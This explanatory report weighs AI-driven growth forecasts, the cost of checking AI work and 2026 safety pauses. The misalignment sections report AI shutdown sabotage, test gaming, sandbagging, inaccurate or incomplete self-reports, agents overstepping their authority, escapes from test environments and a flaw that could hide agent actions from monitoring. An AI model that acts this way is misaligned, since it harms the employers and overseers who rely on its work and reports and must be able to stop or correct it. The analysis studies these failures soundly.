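Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their forecasts. The economy spends part of its output on new ideas, which improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. The fast-transition models include a version of this feedback too, so weak links are the main reason the results differ.

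In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and by 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been with steady growth. In the long run, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task, but falls back to a low rate if people always have to do 3% of them. The two cases look the same for about 75 years, so output figures from that period would not show which one is coming.

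The second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Economic growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Jones showed an even faster version in May 2026, with 13% growth in 2040.

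The second simulation starts in 2020 with growth jumping to 4.2%, and the American economy has not kept up anything like that pace since. The result is safer read as an explosion in growth about 40 years after machines throughout the economy start to improve like computers. Even on these generous assumptions, the last weak links take decades to disappear.

An AI would need to be good at nearly all kinds of task to make everyone rich, but it could do enormous damage if it were good at only one, because the failure of one part can stop a whole system. Jones warns that somebody could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

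### Whether σ is really that low

Nobody has measured σ across all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, including a literature survey that supports a mean of 0.3 and newer papers with estimates from 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates also capture firms shifting tasks from workers to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are, so the true σ should be lower.

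Computing power has become vastly cheaper and firms use vastly more of it, yet the share of business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily stand in for other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as its price dropped.

This is decent evidence that σ is below 1, but not that it is 0.3. The newer studies are quite compatible with a σ of 0.5, which would raise the gain from free cognitive work from 19% to 50% (see the table above).

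A higher σ would change the near future much less in the simulations. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the strength of the feedback, in which growth explodes if the result is above 1:

strength ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) ÷ growth rate of output

For private business this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. For the computer industry, with an initial automation rate of about 4%, it is about 2. Raising σ to 0.5 would lift the private business figure to 1.3, so growth would eventually explode in private business too. But that explosion would be more than 150 years away according to a companion formula, so how fast machines take over tasks matters much more for this century than the exact value of σ. The formula is only approximate. For the computer industry it gives 23 years, compared with about 40 in the full simulation.

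Replacing people with AI may also get harder over time. *AI and Scale* (2026) models computer vision, where a firm pays a large fixed cost to train a system and a small cost each time it uses it, so automation is profitable only at a large enough scale. In the model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI starts above 1 and falls below it as automation spreads, and 23% of firms, employing 60% of workers, automate by 2035. This elasticity differs from σ because it includes the effect of tasks moving from people to AI. Its decline is still a reason not to extrapolate from early adopters, since people may be much harder to replace in later tasks than in the first ones firms automate.

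### New methods and robots

Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, but it can still represent technical progress because they define tasks broadly. A new method makes an existing task cheaper and never removes it from the list. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

The broad definition of a task also covers inventions that seem to remove tasks. Email did not make envelopes cheaper to sort, but on this definition the task was always to deliver a message, and email is a very cheap way to do it. The definition is consistent, but it makes weak links hard to identify in advance, because a task that looks impossible to automate may be only one method of doing something else. The two economists also tried a version of the model in which people can invent new kinds of products. They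 report that this made the model much more complicated and left many of its predictions the same.

Physical work is the more obvious limit on today's AI. Machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in 1988. A common explanation is that human vision and movement evolved over millions of years, whereas people did not evolve to play chess. Self-driving cars show how long physical tasks can take to automate. Jones notes that more than twenty years have passed since DARPA, the American military research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

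The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, thinks the weak links will disappear much sooner than Jones does. He quotes the faster 13% figure for 2040, which matches Jones's May slides and not the March paper, and he expects growth of at least 30% by then. He predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade. He thinks AI became a general-purpose learner about ten years ago, but the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023 and so barely reflect that change. He expects the rise in METR's time horizons to extend to physical tasks. He argues that robot software can already learn well enough and mainly needs more computing power and data, and that the remaining work is fairly ordinary hardware engineering.

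His disagreement with Jones is almost entirely about when robots will be able to do all remaining human work. If they could do it in 2030, the model would also predict explosive growth. But the evidence for 2030 is weak. METR's time horizons mainly cover software, and the two robotics papers he cites are about dexterity, which does not show that a robot could rewire an old house more cheaply than an electrician.

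Bayesian Investor also says that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. That is true only if investment can increase the supply of every other input. He expects limits on energy after 2030, and Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create land or natural resources. If energy or land becomes the scarce input, σ determines how much it limits output, as it did for labour.

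The March paper has no direct answer to a forecast of capable robots by 2030. The closest it comes is the computer-industry simulation, in which machines of every kind improve faster, including those that do physical work. The simulated change still takes decades, because machines take over the remaining tasks gradually.

### Whether the model leaves out what is new about AI

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) says that a growth economist would have recognised every building block of the model ten years ago. He wrote on 11 March about the January version, whose baseline had output only 4% higher by 2040. The 29 March version reports the computer-industry case next to that baseline. Parts of this version bear on his objections, though it does not mention him.

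In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once. One objection is that inventors would instead target the bottlenecks, because solving them is more profitable. But that has always been true, so the historical automation rate already reflects seventy years of inventors working on bottlenecks. The objection therefore matters only if AI makes it easier to direct research at them.

He also proposes adding digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment in AI. The model already counts AI as capital, and capital can fully replace people in any task it does well enough. A separate stock would therefore change the results only if digital workers multiplied or improved faster than other machines. They clearly do now, and the computer-industry simulation captures some of this.

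A better criticism is that the model has a single stock of ideas. Discoveries about tractors and about training AI both go into it, so AI research cannot speed up progress in AI in particular. The model's design therefore rules out recursive self-improvement, which is the main reason many people expect a fast transition. The computer-industry case does not solve this problem, because it makes every machine improve faster, not just AI. Coey adds that AI may change the returns to research, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, whereas the model holds those returns at past values.

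Coey's last objection is about work that people and AI do together. In the model, a better computer supplies more of the tasks around a purely human task, but never makes a person better at the human task itself. A doctor who gets a useful second opinion from a chatbot during an examination does not fit the model well. One could split the examination into smaller tasks, each done by either the doctor or the chatbot, but it is not obvious that real work divides so neatly. If it does not, AI could strengthen the weak links without replacing anybody. Coey has not built an alternative model, and he concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than modelling them.

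The automation rates look slow for cognitive work. At 1.7% a year, machines need about 40 years to take over half of the remaining human tasks, and at the computer industry's average of 4.2% they need about 16. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining research work, and recent doublings have taken months. This comparison overstates AI's progress because test tasks are not jobs, but the gap is so wide that office work could easily be automated several times faster than in either simulation.

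On the figures above, faster automation of office work alone would raise output by about 19% at first and perhaps by half once people had changed jobs, which falls short of explosive growth. One plausible path is a decade of unusually good growth, followed by a slower period whose length depends on progress in robotics.

### Software as a present-day test

Programming is the best place to look for weak links now, because AI has already transformed one part of the work and left much of the rest to people. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of the AI tools they used. The study matched adopters with similar developers and tracked what happened after each new kind of tool arrived.

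Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines of code, raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer, and 180% with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan, the developers started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. With an elasticity of 0.25, the production function above implies that 2.8 times as much code yields 30% more releases if coding makes up about 57% of the cost of a release. An infinite amount of code would then raise releases by only 33%. On this reading, the tools can raise releases little further until something speeds up the remaining steps, such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and getting it to users, or until developers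 spend the time they save on those steps.

Most of the study's limitations mean that the true effect could be larger than the one it measured. Quartz (2026) notes that the study covers public code and app stores but not the software companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. Autonomous agents also became widely available only in mid-2025, so some of the extra code may not have shipped yet.

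The finding by Demirer and colleagues that total app use did not rise is weaker evidence than the releases. People have only so many hours a day for apps, so total use might not rise even if nothing held back software production. Flat use could therefore reflect limited demand rather than a weak link in production.

Another count of software output also suggests uneven gains. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that packages about AI account for most of the recent acceleration in software package updates. Updates to other packages follow much the same pattern as before ChatGPT. If coding tools were speeding up work on all software equally, the increase should have been much more even. The AI packages may have more money and attention behind them, or their developers may be better at using the tools. If the difference is skill, other developers could still catch up, and the gap between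 releases and code should start to narrow as the tools spread.

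## Residual misalignment and the cost of checking AI work

Review is one of the human steps between AI-written code and a finished release. It is necessary because AI makes mistakes, as human programmers do, and because training leaves some unintended behaviour, known as residual misalignment. Review can use up much of the time AI saves.

### Misalignment, error and lack of skill

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, to repair a payroll program that fails an automated test. If the agent cannot find the fault, it lacks skill. If it tries to fix the fault but changes the wrong line, that is an honest error. If it could have fixed the fault but instead makes the program recognise the test and return the expected answer, that is misalignment. Misalignment can waste a great deal of money even without a catastrophic loss of control, a far more serious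 situation in which AI systems act against people's interests and nobody can stop or correct them.

A company often cannot tell from a single bad result whether the AI system lacked skill or was misaligned, and the two call for different remedies. A more capable model will usually fix a lack of skill. Honest errors turn up more or less anywhere, so a company can estimate their number by checking a sample. Misaligned behaviour tends to collect where checks are weakest, because developers train models by rewarding work that scores well, which also rewards any flaw the scoring misses. Passing the checks is therefore weaker evidence of good work than it would be for a system that makes only honest errors. A more capable model may also find more ways to pass a bad test.

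*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses the term "counterfeit utility" for work that meets the measured target but not the purpose behind it. In one of its examples, a school pays for a tutoring system that raises student satisfaction scores by giving away the answers, and the students learn less.

A system may also put in less effort where nobody can measure it. If its training rewarded reports that looked thorough, a system asked to review 200 contracts might read the first 40 closely and skim the rest. This is hard to document because a mediocre report looks the same whether or not the system could have done better. Testers would have to give it the same contracts again, score its review of each one, and see whether the work improved.

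Actions beyond what the user authorised are easier to observe. Catalini and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs while working on maths problems. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. The experimenters attribute this mainly to training that rewards finishing the task, rather than to a survival instinct. They designed the test to provoke this behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often an office agent would exceed its authority. But a 7% failure rate on an explicit instruction is a good reason not to let an agent make payments without approval. Such limits reduce the benefit even when the agent behaves perfectly, and a developer that is worried enough may not release the model at all.

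### What checking does to the savings

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the burden of checking AI output a "verification tax". In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026), he argues that earlier computers largely avoided it. A spreadsheet can carry a user's mistake through a thousand cells, but its arithmetic is reliable, so nobody has to redo the sums. AI can make plausible errors, and noticing them takes much of the expertise that the AI was supposed to replace. In spring 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion containing fabricated citations that its own reviewers missed and the opposing lawyers found.

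An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a task costs 1 when a person does it. AI does it for 0.05, a person checks the result for 0.25, and one result in ten is so bad that a person has to redo the task, which adds 0.10 on average.

| Case | AI work | Checking | Redoing | Undetected failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
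| AI becomes free | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Checking costs half as much | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Rare, expensive failures | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

At the starting point, AI already cuts the cost by 60%. Making it free saves only another 0.05, while halving the cost of checking saves 0.125. The last row adds one failure in a thousand tasks that gets past the checker and costs 500 times as much as the task. This adds 0.50 to the average cost and removes most of the saving. (People also cause rare disasters, so the 0.50 should include only the failures that AI adds.)

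A company may not pay for all of this damage itself. If such failures happened twice as often, the total cost would be 1.40 and the company should go back to using people. But if customers and strangers bore nine tenths of the damage, the company's own cost would be only 0.50 and it would carry on using AI.

It can also make sense not to check. Because one result in ten is bad, an unchecked task costs 0.05 plus, on average, a tenth of the damage a bad result does. This is cheaper than 0.40 as long as a bad result does damage worth less than 3.5 times the cost of the task. Checking is therefore worthwhile for a court filing, where a bad result does far more damage than that, but not for a birthday greeting.

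How much checking holds back the whole economy depends on the other weak links. Even if AI were free and never needed correcting, people could produce only four times their old output if checking a task took a quarter as much work as doing it. In the weak-link formula from the previous section, with σ at 0.5, making all cognitive work four times as productive raises total output by 33%, two thirds of the 50% gain from infinite productivity. But if AI could do tasks that make up 95% of all costs, the same amount of checking would reduce the gain from 20-fold to about 3.5-fold. Checking on this scale would be a moderate problem for the early benefits of AI and a severe one for a fast transition.

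### The measurability gap

Catalini and colleagues build a model of the whole economy in which people's capacity to check AI is the main limit on growth. They line up all tasks from 0 to 1, with the hardest to automate at 1, and give each task i two costs:

cost to automate = i/K

cost to verify = w × t/S

K is computing power combined with the knowledge that AI can use, w is the wage, S is the experience of the people who check, and t is the time before a mistake shows up, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for a venture capital investment. Firms automate a task if automating it costs less than the wage, and they can afford to check the work if checking costs less than a budget, B.

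The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply enough minus the share that people can afford to check. The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks that pass both tests. Suppose AI can do 60% of tasks cheaply enough, people can afford to check 50%, and 35% pass both tests. These invented figures divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
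|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: 35% | Runaway Risk Zone: 25% |
| Not yet cheap to automate | Human Artisan Zone: 15% | Pure Tacit Zone: 25% |

Answering routine customer questions would be in the Safe Industrial Zone. Rewiring a house would be in the Human Artisan Zone, because an instrument can test the wiring in minutes but a machine cannot yet install it. Corporate strategy is in the Pure Tacit Zone for now, but it would move to the Runaway Risk Zone if AI learned to write convincing strategies, because nobody would know for years whether they were good.

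In this example, 25% of tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, but the gap is only 10 percentage points because the 15% of tasks that people can check but AI cannot do are subtracted from that 25%. If AI became able to do every task and checking did not improve, the verifiable share would rise from 35% to 50%, and the Runaway Risk Zone would double to 50%.

The widening gap follows from the model only because Catalini and colleagues assume that more computing power makes tasks cheaper to do but no cheaper to check. They also assume that people gain experience by doing routine work and lose it at a constant rate. It follows that if AI takes over the routine work, fewer people will later know enough to check it, unless they practise in some other way. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop" and cite a study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell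 by 16% relative to other workers.

The model's values for the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power are assumptions. So is its premise that AI systems drift away from human intentions whenever the gap is positive, and much faster if AI does the checking. None of this is estimated from data, so the model cannot show how large the problem is or when it will arrive.

Some of the assumptions also make checking look like a tighter limit than it probably is:

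- The cost to verify rises in proportion to the time before a mistake comes to light. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the checker remains responsible for the whole period. But an engineer who approves a bridge does not stop working until the bridge is old, and carrying that risk usually costs far less than years of wages.
- Unchecked AI work adds nothing to output, even when it is correct. In practice, people get plenty of value from translations that nobody has checked.
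- Once a machine can do a check, such as running an automated test, the model counts it as ordinary production. What remains under "checking" is by definition the part that only people can do.

Catalini and colleagues say that human verification strictly caps the value that AI can create, but their equations do not establish this. In their model, useful AI labour is total AI labour multiplied by the share that people can verify. If that share stayed at 50%, useful AI labour would keep growing along with computing power. The formula accounts for whether people can afford to check a given kind of task, but not for whether they have enough hours to check a million copies of it. Verification would cap useful AI labour only if the verifiable share kept falling almost as fast as total AI labour grew. They predict that the share will fall to zero in the long run, but they have not yet worked this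 out formally.

### A company that ran short of reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that ran into the problem of the million copies. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

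By the end, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. This figure covers the 564 developers with at least three active months and includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues' main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain, which compares developers with their own earlier output and removes changes common to everyone. The researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company had a lot of new code and put no limit on spending for AI tools. Spending on the main AI tool rose more than tenfold per pull request, so the cost of AI work can rise when people use more of it.

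The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company coped mostly by letting AI review the code. The share of pull requests that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviews also became less detailed, with the share of pull requests that had a written human comment falling from about 39% to 21%.

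Although the share of pull requests with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, people did not do less reviewing. The number of pull requests tripled, so the number with a human comment rose by about two thirds. But the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

So the company reached its target despite a shortage of reviewers by lowering its standard for human checking. A strict weak link would have stopped it. It is unclear whether the company lost anything by doing this. Neither the proportion of changes that developers later reversed nor the rate of merging went up. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, which may take years to cause trouble.

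Reviewers at another company were less positive. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software firm. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 56% of respondents had found it harder to keep up with reviews, while 22% had found it easier. 40% said subtly incorrect code had become more common, and 26% said it had become less common. Almost half said code authors were more often unable to explain their own changes.

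Checking takes longer partly because reviewers used to go easier on colleagues who usually wrote good code, but now they often cannot tell how much of a change the colleague wrote or even read. One developer said he had to review everything as if an intern had written it. There is also some support for the Missing Junior Loop, because 62% agreed that their reviews felt less like mentoring than before, but this is far from showing that the firm will run out of experts.

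### Cheating and the measurement of capability

Misalignment can also make it hard to find out what a model can do. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes this cheating as breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes in the tasks. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts.

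| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Research & Development World reports that the middle estimate has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because excluding the cheating removes the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, although the finding is unfavourable to OpenAI.

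Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's skill, because the model might have completed some of the tasks properly if the loopholes had been closed. For an employer, though, 11.3 hours is probably the most relevant figure, since a task completed by cheating is usually worthless. An employer who did not notice the cheating would think the figure was closer to 270 hours.

This is a serious problem for forecasts, because the highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. By Tadepalli's estimate, that many doublings would automate more than 98% of the research still left to humans, so the same test results could mean that people still have a lot of research to do or almost none. A laboratory using such a model for research would have a similar difficulty, because it would have to find out which reported improvements were real.

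### Letting AI check AI

AI could also do the checking. Finding a mistake is often easier than avoiding one, and AI review gets cheaper as computing does. In the invented example, an AI check that cost 0.01 and worked as well as the human one would reduce the total cost from 0.40 to 0.16.

How well AI can check AI work depends on whether the author and the checker make the same mistakes. Suppose one result in ten is faulty and an AI checker misses one fault in ten. One result in a hundred is then faulty but approved. A second checker whose oversights are unrelated to the first's reduces this to one in a thousand. But if the second checker misses the same faults as the first, the figure stays at one in a hundred, and adding more copies of the checker doesn't lower it.

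Catalini and colleagues expect errors to be strongly correlated, because models with similar designs and training data accept the same false statements. A company would then see many approvals and feel safer than it is. The argument is reasonable, but they assume the size of the effect in their model. They also compare AI checking with human checking, when the realistic alternative for much AI work is no checking. A tired human who approves changes without reading them isn't an independent check either.

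Misalignment worsens correlated errors in a way that honest mistakes do not. If developers train a model using an AI checker's verdicts as the reward, the training favours faults the checker overlooks. A checker that misses one fault in ten at the start could later miss a much larger share, even if it has not changed.

The two studies of code review give AI checkers only moderate support. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because the people with the most reviews to do were the most likely to try it. The study by He and colleagues found no rise in reversed changes after AI took over much of the reviewing. This is encouraging, but changes whose faults nobody had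 noticed yet would not have been reversed. Neither study measured how often AI authors and AI reviewers miss the same problem. A company could estimate this by planting faults in its code and counting how many the AI reviewer finds, though real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

Correlated errors are much less of a worry when the check uses a completely different method. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, and a small conventional program can then confirm that every step follows from the ones before. The program checks only the logic, so a false proof gains no advantage from sounding plausible. An AI could spend months searching for a proof that might take seconds to check. Catalini and colleagues describe such tasks as easy to verify and expect people to use AI safely for them without understanding how it found the answer.

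Even with formal verification, people have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem still passes. This takes little work for a famous conjecture, which many mathematicians can read and agree on, but a lot for a payroll system, where somebody would first have to write down exactly what every employee should be paid in every situation. Catalini and colleagues also list protein folding as easy to verify, but this example is less convincing because confirming a new predicted structure can take months in a laboratory. Formal checks could therefore remove most of the checking work in mathematics and parts of software, but much less of it in law, management or medicine.

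### Whether newer models need less checking

As evidence for the verification tax, Frey contrasts the gains in customer service, where the work is standardised and easy to evaluate, with METR's trial, in which AI tools made experienced programmers about 19% slower on their own projects. He attributes the slowdown largely to time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting, so checking caused only part of it. The trial also used tools from early 2025, so one could fairly object that the tax has fallen since.

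Some indirect evidence supports this, including METR's later survey of technical workers, although the survey relies on the workers' own estimates. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers relied less and less on human review as the models improved, with no visible loss of quality. But they were also getting more practice with the tools, and the study could not separate the two effects. Changes labelled as AI-written still took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from first human review to approval. The gain in the company's older code was also small and statistically uncertain, which fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects.

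However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is much newer than the tools in METR's trial, cheated more than any public model METR had previously tested this way. Fewer honest errors would not reduce the need for checking if cheating became more common.

Even if models improve steadily, the remaining failures can justify a lot of checking. In the invented example, suppose only one result in a hundred is bad instead of one in ten. Checking is then worthwhile only if a bad result causes damage of more than 26 times the cost of the task, compared with 3.5 times before. Companies would sensibly stop checking most routine work, and the savings would be large. They would keep checking work where a single failure is very expensive, such as surgery plans or changes to a bank's payment system.

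Even a better model may need extensive testing to prove that it is reliable enough for that work. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand tasks, a company needs to see it complete about 3,000 representative tasks in a row without a failure. Some industries need far more testing. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners, including a software architect for driver-assistance systems whose target is one failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34 years for a thousand cars driving day and night. Engineers avoid most of that testing by analysing the design and adding backup systems, but analysis is harder for generative AI because the same input can produce different outputs. A new model might also fail in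 new ways, so some of the testing would have to be repeated with each release.

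## Deliberate delay for the sake of safety

Deliberate delay means that a developer or government holds back an AI system that it could train or use now, to make the system safer or to learn more about its risks. For example, a company might withhold a working model because of worrying test results. This differs from delay caused by institutional friction, such as a hospital taking three years to change its procedures.

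A developer can pause training, withhold a finished model, or release a model but restrict some functions to certain users. Developers did all three in 2026, because their models were still somewhat misaligned and had become good at breaking into computer systems.

The length of such a delay is hard to plan. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that pacing means laboratories take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether or not they want to, rather than delaying for a fixed period.

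### Pauses in training

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, this pause lasted two weeks and covered its latest models intended for release.

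Some of the work stopped for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The model sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one about the capital of France, according to Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026). OpenAI halted training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

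Sydney von Arx, founder of the safety organisation Nightingale, told Exame that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or just patch the problem. Besides closing one gap, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and cut off internet access.

But METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Better containment also does not explain why the models keep looking for ways to escape.

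Anthropic also paused part of its training after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during external tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments (sets of scored practice tasks). By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

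Anthropic had also frozen changes to its environments for about a month in April, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. The freeze applied to changes, so it is not clear that any training stopped. In the same period, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

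### Withheld models and restricted functions

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and later confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. It began the rollout on 3 September (*GPT-6 Astra*).

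OpenAI initially limited use of the model for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later. It warned that the extra checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not release the model. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authorised task without asking, as Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Users want an agent that works around obstacles, but such an agent may also work around limits on what it is allowed to do. OpenAI's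 head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the right balance remains difficult to find.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the new model more often leaves out obstacles it met when it describes its work. This resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. GPT-6.2 may still be better than the shelved model, or OpenAI may have lowered its standards since September.

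The newer model also has tighter restrictions on cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledges that these restrictions limit some legitimate research and make the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Researchers who look for flaws in order to fix them may therefore be worse off with the newer model.

### How many weeks the delays cost

| What the developer held back | Estimated delay |
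|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer | 2 weeks, longer for some runs |
| OpenAI's most capable models with tools, September | 11 days |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | 0 to 4 weeks after 7 August |
| Release of a successor to GPT-6 Astra | 2½ to 7 weeks |
| Advanced cybersecurity functions for most users | No end date |

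The estimates for the two releases are rough. Astra's rollout began 27 days after the 7 August warning, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the planned date was unclear. For the successor, the range is the time from the start or end of October to 17 November. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra while they waited for the successor, so they lost only the improvement.

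The rows also overlap. A pause in training may have caused a late release, so adding the rows together would count some weeks twice. The two OpenAI training pauses alone total 25 days.

Permanent safeguards may delay developers as much as the pauses do. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it monitors. Genewein and colleagues' figures for cheaper hardware and rising investment imply that the computation available to developers grows about 3.75-fold a year. At that rate, a 20% overhead on all of it would put a laboratory about seven weeks behind where it would otherwise be, and the lag would not grow over time. The true lag is probably shorter, because OpenAI does not monitor all its computation this way.

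Outsiders cannot estimate several of the losses caused by the pauses. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Staff may have made up some of the lost time with other work, and nobody knows what accidents the pauses prevented. A week lost in training also doesn't necessarily delay a benefit by a week, as with the hospitals in the first section.

A longer delay would be easier to notice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down together, and Exame reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. In the invented economy from the first section, the yearly gain from AI rises to 20 units in ten years. That economy would lose 20 units in total, a fifth of a year's output without AI, if it started one year later, and 40 if it started two years later.

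In that example, the catastrophe reduced output by 400 units over twenty years compared with the fast path, so a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it made the catastrophe less likely by about five percentage points. Over thirty years, the loss would be 800 units and the threshold would fall to 2.5 points. The calculation counts only output, not the people a catastrophe might kill or those who would die waiting for a cure.

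### How much risk is worth taking

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how long a society should run a technology that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained.

The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Call this ratio v, the yearly growth rate g and the yearly risk δ. Running AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as:

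v < g/δ

Here g/δ is 10, which is higher than the 6 Jones sets for v today, so society should start. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and another increase in consumption matters less to them. How fast v rises depends on γ, a measure of risk aversion.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running AI | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
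| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
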